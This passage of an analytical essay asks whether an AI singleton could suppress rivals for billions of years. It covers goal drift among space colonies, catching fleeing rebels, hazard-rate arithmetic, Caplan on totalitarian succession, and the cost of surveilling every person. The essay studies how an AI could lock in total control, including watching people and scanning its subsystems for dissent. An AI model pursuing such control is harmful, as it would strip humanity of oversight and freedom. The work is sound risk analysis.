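The singleton could also use longer journeys so that fewer generations of colonies are needed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's short journeys produce many generations and so give selection much more opportunity than long-range launches would. Crossing the Galaxy in steps of ten light-years takes 10,000 generations. If each founding has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the goals, a line of colonies has about a 37% chance of completing the crossing with them intact. With steps of 1,000 light-years, the crossing takes 100 generations and the chance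 rises to 99%. Longer steps do not prevent changes that come from local learning, which depend on how long a colony has existed.

The location of a change would also matter. A colony that changed its goals in the interior would be surrounded by loyal neighbours, while one at the frontier would have empty space ahead of it. Suppose the loyal colonists advance at half the speed of light and the deviant's descendants advance 1% faster. After 100,000 years the deviants would be 500 light-years ahead and could spread sideways, blocking their neighbours' path. The singleton could prevent this by sending its own probes as fast as physics allows, so that no deviant could overtake them, but this would use some resources that it could have saved by expanding more slowly.

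Rebels who fled early would not necessarily keep their lead. In Sandberg's analysis, a probe that leaves later by a delay $d$ still arrives first if

$$\frac{L}{v_1} > d + \frac{L}{v_2}$$

where $L$ is the distance and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the early and late probes. Suppose rebels leave for the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, at 50% of the speed of light. If the singleton sends a probe 1,000 years later at 51%, and we ignore the expansion of space, its probe arrives about 97,000 years before them. The rebels' best chance would be a nearby star, where they could arrive before the singleton responded, or a place so remote that the singleton could no longer reach it at all.

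### Whether separated colonies would stay alike

Millidge regards distance as the last protection of independence. An AI that hears from its origin once in a million years has plenty of time to develop in its own way, and one that can never hear from it again is free of its control. Millidge adds that even perfectly aligned agents would behave differently after a long separation, because they would have different histories.

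Forethought thinks goals could survive the separation. If each expedition has stable values, every colony can keep the original goals without hearing from the others, and enough error correction can preserve those values over long times and distances. If colonies have developed different methods for pursuing their goals by the time they meet again, they could settle these differences with a procedure that each had preserved unchanged since before they separated.

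Identical colonies could coordinate to some extent without messages. Suppose two colonies 1,000 light-years apart notice an unclaimed star between them. If both follow the rule that the nearer colony takes it, each can work out what the other will do, and they avoid a conflict. But this works only when they have the same information. If one colony discovered that a common type of power station eventually explodes, the other would go on building them for at least another 1,000 years. A procedure for settling differences also works only if both sides follow it, and a colony whose goals had changed might not.

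The disagreement depends on whether an AI's goals need correction from outside. Millidge accepts that two civilizations could remain aligned forever without contact if designers could make goals that stayed fixed without later correction. If goals stay stable only because others keep checking and correcting them, separated colonies will drift. A colony could do some of the checking itself, with its own stored original and its own supervisors, but nobody could rescue it if those failed.

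Distance makes one kind of independence inevitable, since the centre cannot overrule a colony it cannot reach in time. The colony would become a rival only if it also had goals of its own. As long as the colonies kept the same goals, they might still count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense, even without a working centre. But if one colony's goals changed, the others might not find out for thousands of years.

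### A singleton that stays at home

A singleton could avoid most of these problems by not expanding far. Forethought notes that a singleton that left only to survive the end of the Earth could settle a few neighbouring solar systems and keep the communication delay between them to a few years. It would then have few colonies to supervise, each close enough for regular inspections.

A singleton that kept to a handful of stars would also have to stop everyone else from leaving. Forethought warns that anyone who escaped could build a separate civilization and eventually threaten the singleton. One escape might be enough, because the fugitives would have the rest of the Galaxy to themselves. If they settled one star in a million, they would have about 100,000 stars, far more than the singleton. Forethought thinks unauthorized travel would probably stop being a danger once the singleton controlled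 every accessible resource in space, but it would have to expand to do that.

Waiting is a less extreme option. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies permanently out of reach, and a delay of ten million years about 0.2%. A singleton could therefore spend millions of years testing its probes and the goals they carry before launching any. A delay of a billion years, though, would put about 20% out of reach.

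### Alien civilizations

Forethought argues that a dominant institution could defeat any opponent, but makes an exception for aliens. Such an institution can watch everyone in its own territory and keep them weak, but an alien civilization might already be more powerful when the two first meet.

Forethought cites a 2022 estimate that we will probably not see another civilization for billions of years, even assuming aliens are fairly common. A singleton that had stayed at home until then would have the resources of a few stars, while the aliens might have those of many galaxies. A singleton that had expanded would be stronger, but its frontier colonies would have to deal with the aliens for thousands or millions of years before help arrived.

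The outcome of a meeting would depend largely on whether attack or defence was easier. Sandberg assumes that claimed territory is safe, partly because its owner could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, and an invader would then lose whatever it had used in the attack. This would not deter aliens who wanted something else, such as to remove a possible threat.

If defence were easier than attack, the singleton could keep its territory but stop being a singleton, because it would share its part of the universe with an equal. It could become one again if the expansion of space later separated the two. Forethought observes that a single institution controlling a group of galaxies when such isolation begins will never face outside interference again.

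## What keeping diversity out for a very long time would require

To be alone in its group of galaxies when they lose contact with the others, a singleton would have to keep control for about 150 billion years. Its chance of doing so depends on its hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that it loses its position, given that it has kept it so far. If the hazard rate is a constant $h$ per year, the chance of lasting $t$ years is

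$$(1-h)^t \approx e^{-ht}$$

The odds are even when this equals one half, which requires

$$h \approx \frac{\ln 2}{t} \approx \frac{0.69}{t}$$

| Time to last | Annual risk that gives even odds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | About 7 in 10,000 |
| 1 million years | About 7 in 10 million |
| 1 billion years | About 7 in 10 billion |

A yearly risk of failure low enough for a singleton to last a million years may be far too high for it to last a billion. If a singleton has even odds of lasting a million years and its yearly risk stays constant, its chance of lasting a billion is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>.

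Risks from separate causes add up. If six independent causes contribute equally, the risk from each can be no higher than about 1.2 in 10 million a year for the singleton to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Removing one of the six completely would make the singleton last only a fifth longer on average.

### If the risk falls over time

The result changes completely if the singleton becomes safer as it gets older. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that. All the future risks then add up to only 2%, and the chance of lasting forever is

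$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{0.01}{2^k}\right) \approx 0.98$$

A falling risk is not always enough. If the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit, so the singleton is certain to fail eventually. But the total grows so slowly that failure could be extremely far away:

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
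|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | About 2 in 10<sup>44</sup> | Practically zero |
| 1% divided by the number of the century | 97% | 91% | 85% |
| 1%, halving every century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a risk might fall in this way. If the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40, they could turn a brief advantage into permanent control. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

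If each of these stages has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing the 17 stages needed to reach a million years is 84%. Reaching a billion years takes ten more stages, and the chance is still 76%. Failure is still certain eventually, as in the second row of the table, but the chance of success stays above 50% until about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> years have passed. To have a real chance of lasting forever, the leaders would also have to make each stage safer than the one before.

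Forethought's 2023 lock-in report points out that an institution could start with enough protection to stay stable for a few decades and add more as its technology improved. This depends on protection improving faster than new dangers appear, which no government has managed for very long.

### Why past states fell

Forethought attributes the instability of past states to four main causes, which it thinks a dominant AI-based order could largely avoid.

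Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a lasting regime. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years before it lost a world war, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquistadors and their local allies defeated it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A single dominant AI would have no foreign states to deal with, though it might still meet aliens.

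States also change when their leaders age and die, because successors have different views. An AI does not age, and with copies in many places it could survive accidents and attempts to destroy it.

New technology can favour new values. Agriculture brought larger groups of people together and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes once a civilization had invented everything important. Forethought considers it implausible that, even before then, an invention would favour some set of values so strongly that a powerless group could defeat a dominant one.

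The remaining cause is rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or refuse to stop them, which would not happen if loyal AIs did those jobs. Others succeed against a loyal army, but this is implausible if the rulers are much stronger than everyone else.

This account gives good reasons not to apply the failure rate of human states directly to a singleton, but it does not establish the singleton's own rate. Solving one problem may also help very little. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, since a dictator who never aged would still face wars, coups and revolts.

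Holden Karnofsky gives a similar list of causes in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), but he suggests that technology could remove all of them except perhaps competition between societies. He expects this to be the hardest to eliminate because technologically advanced societies could still attack one another. A singleton has no such competitors at first, but if it ever allowed one to become established, it would face this cause of instability again.

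### Caplan on totalitarian succession

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined whether the short lives of totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. He argues that the regimes changed because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the consequences of the old policies, not because those policies were unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

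On this view, the main problem was succession. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Gorbachev's reforms led to the Soviet Union's collapse, which Caplan thinks the Politburo could have avoided by considering only hard-line candidates. Potential successors lost faith in the system partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with the outside world, but it would then learn more slowly and eventually fall dangerously behind its rivals.

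A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare their own with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation would make it more stable, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against only dangerous changes. He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. His estimate was 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if it did not decrease.

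An AI singleton would face a succession problem whenever it replaced itself with a new version. It could follow Caplan's advice to the Politburo and approve only versions that shared its goals, and it could examine a candidate's computations as well as its behaviour. Caplan thinks better surveillance of the public would have done little for the Soviet Union, because the real danger was hidden sceptics within the party. An AI that could read its subsystems' thoughts could use that ability to look for hidden dissent among them.

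Totalitarian control can also make leaders miss threats, and this drawback might carry over to AI. People in these regimes were afraid to report bad news because it sounded like disloyalty, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A singleton that retrained every subsystem that disagreed with it might teach the others to withhold warnings. It would be harder to overthrow from within but more likely to overlook an unfamiliar threat.

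### Six tasks

A singleton would have to succeed at several tasks at once to keep diversity out. Most individual failures would not end its rule, because it could repair them if it noticed them soon enough.

| Task | A failure the singleton could repair | A failure that would end its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent outsiders from building rivals | Outsiders build an AI that the singleton can still switch off | The new AI gains defences that the singleton cannot overcome |
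| Control the means of copying | Some copies escape onto computers that the singleton can shut down | Escaped copies control and can defend their own factories and power stations |
| Keep goals aligned across versions | One version drifts, and the singleton restores an earlier one | Versions with different goals control different regions, and none can overrule the rest |
| Remove deviants while they are rare | A deviant lineage spreads through one data centre | A deviant lineage disables the monitors everywhere |
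| Survive disasters | An earthquake destroys several sites | A disaster destroys every site |
| Respond to new technology | Someone invents a weapon, and the singleton develops a defence before anyone uses it | Someone uses the weapon to break the singleton's control before it can respond |

Goal drift doesn't end an AI's dominance if all its versions drift in the same direction. The AI may also lose any reason to undo the drift, since an AI usually judges a repair by its current goals. Error correction would preserve a perfect record of the original goals, but someone would still have to want to restore them.

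The chance of repair matters as much as the number of failures. If dangerous failures occur at a rate $f$ per year and the singleton fails to repair a fraction $u$ of them, its hazard rate is

$$h = f \times u$$

Suppose outsiders start building a dangerous AI once a year on average. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, the singleton can miss only about 7 in 10 million of these projects, even if it never fails at anything else. If outsiders start only one project per century, it can miss about 7 in 100,000. Forethought expects an institution to learn from each mistake it notices, which would make $u$ fall over time. But a singleton would learn little from mistakes it never noticed or that were too rare to study.

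Whether a failure can be repaired also depends on how easy it is to attack a defended position. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Any rival that managed to settle a star would then be as safe from conquest as the singleton, so preventing rivals from settling one would matter far more than being able to win a war against them.

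### How much control would be enough

Forethought argues that an institution with uncontested economic and military power could stop outsiders from overthrowing it. Loyal AIs would do all its essential work, so people could not harm it by going on strike. If necessary, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person constantly.

In 2022, renting the computing power to run one such AI might have cost about $10 an hour. Using one to watch each of the world's eight billion people around the clock would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. At a hundredth of that price, it would cost $7 trillion a year. Forethought reports that computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, and it expects AI to make the world much richer, so the cost would probably not be an obstacle for long.

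It also doubts that a singleton would need to go nearly so far. The singleton would have to control powerful weapons and stop people from escaping into unclaimed parts of space. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, but only if they could change its AIs' goals or help someone build a threatening technology. MacAskill adds that a ruler able to design future citizens might not need to watch them at all, because it could create people who would never want to rebel.

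Watching other AIs would be harder than watching people. A loyal AI may not understand what a more capable one is doing, so Forethought expects the institution might need to have the most advanced AI itself or ban any AI better than its own. Stagnation is therefore risky unless the ban works everywhere.

Forethought is unsure how much control would be necessary, mainly because of cybersecurity. An attack might cause damage everywhere in a highly centralized world but would stay local in a decentralized one. As with the American corn crop, sharing a part can expose everyone to the same weakness.

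Smaller failures could also combine. A volcanic eruption might destroy only a few sites, but if those sites monitored a whole continent, deviant copies could multiply there until the singleton replaced the sites. Adding the separate risks therefore underestimates the total if one failure makes others more likely.

Forethought considers its arguments about storing information and defeating opponents solid, but it is less certain that AIs could be given stable goals. It is most confident that a stagnant civilization on Earth could be stable. Leaving aliens aside, it also thinks that a society could more likely than not be stable for a trillion years. These judgments are about whether someone could build such a society, not whether anyone will.

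### Hanson's doubts about lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that immortality leads to neither world domination nor stable values. Biologists long thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software does not age as people do, but it still changes and "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would be separate enough from the rest of its mind to stay fixed while it learned.

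Software is a better comparison for a singleton than firms or nations, which replace their members and cannot restore an earlier one from a file. An old program usually stops working because the systems around it have changed, even if every bit of it is intact. A singleton could prevent such changes in its own systems, but it would still have to adapt to exhausted mines, unfamiliar stars and anything else it could not hold constant.

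Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that global governance might increase decay throughout the world system. Elsewhere on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that a world government could preserve itself more easily because it would have no outside threats, although he expects it to promise more than it could deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had missed the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values. Decay would shorten the time a singleton lasts and competence would extend it, but we don't know which effect would be stronger because there has never been a world government.

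Hanson also points out in his review of MacAskill's book that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a reason to doubt that a singleton would last forever, but not that one could last for hundreds of millions of years.

### The fall of every earlier supreme power

Some sceptics in online debates use "Lonelyton" for a single highest authority that effectively controls its domain but need not be eternal or unchanging. By this standard, Rome, the Aztec Empire, Calvin's Geneva and the British Empire were Lonelytons in smaller worlds, and none of them escaped selection. The British Empire helped start the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated and broke up, and its former parts went on competing. The sceptics conclude that a future Lonelyton must either keep becoming more intelligent or stagnate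 and break up.

These examples had many of the weaknesses on Forethought's list, including foreign rivals, mortal leaders, and dependence on people who could change sides. A commenter on Caplan's 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter gave ancient Egypt as a counterexample, since it lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. But Egypt had many dynasties and some foreign rulers, so it better illustrates the survival of a way of life than of a single authority.

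The sceptics' first alternative, in which the AI keeps becoming more intelligent, is also compatible with a singleton, because the AI could change enormously and still be able to overrule everyone else. Only their second alternative, in which the order falls apart, would bring back independent rivals. Stagnation alone would not necessarily bring them back if nobody else is making progress either.

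### Threats that no singleton could prevent

The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), from Technically Exists, argues that a singleton could not prevent every threat to itself. An inevitable threat eventually eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat does this to every possible agency. No agency can cause such a threat, because the agency could have chosen not to cause it, so the threat would not have been inevitable.

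Most of the post's examples are ways the universe might end. In a heat death, no usable energy remains, so no computer can run. In a Big Rip, the expansion of space tears everything apart, and in a Big Crunch, the universe collapses. Some other essential resource might run out sooner. Another of the post's examples is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of space changes to a lower-energy state and expands at the speed of light.

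If any of these threats is real, no singleton can last forever, but an AI could still remain one until the threat arrived. Most of these threats would not bring diversity back. A singleton that lasted until the heat death, for example, would have kept rivals out for as long as rivals were possible.

Vacuum decay could happen at any time, so it might set a minimum hazard rate that no technology could reduce. But it might not destroy everything, because a bubble of decay spreading at the speed of light would never reach colonies that the expansion of space had already carried too far away.

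### Whether enough time makes failure certain

A singleton will eventually end if its risk of ending in any given century always stays above some fixed minimum, however small. Suppose the risk starts at 1% per century and halves every century until it levels off at one in a million after about 13 centuries. The singleton has about a 97% chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a billion.

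Forethought argues that if society has a fixed chance every year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky similarly argues that even if a society does not want permanence, each new generation gives someone another chance to impose it. The same reasoning makes the end of every singleton almost certain if each has a fixed chance of ending every year. A long horizon therefore supports either conclusion, depending on which rate is assumed.

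We also do not know a singleton's hazard rate, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than an average estimate suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the annual risk is one in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in a trillion. The chance of surviving for a million years is then about 10%, because a singleton with the lower risk would almost certainly survive. Calculating from the average risk, about nine in 10,000, would make survival for that long seem practically impossible.

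Survival would then be evidence about which kind of singleton it was. After 10,000 years, the chance that it had the lower risk would have risen from 10% to about 99.96%. This reasoning applies only to dangers that were present during those 10,000 years. A long period without rebellion would be almost no evidence of how the singleton would do against aliens, or in the unfamiliar conditions around a dying Sun.
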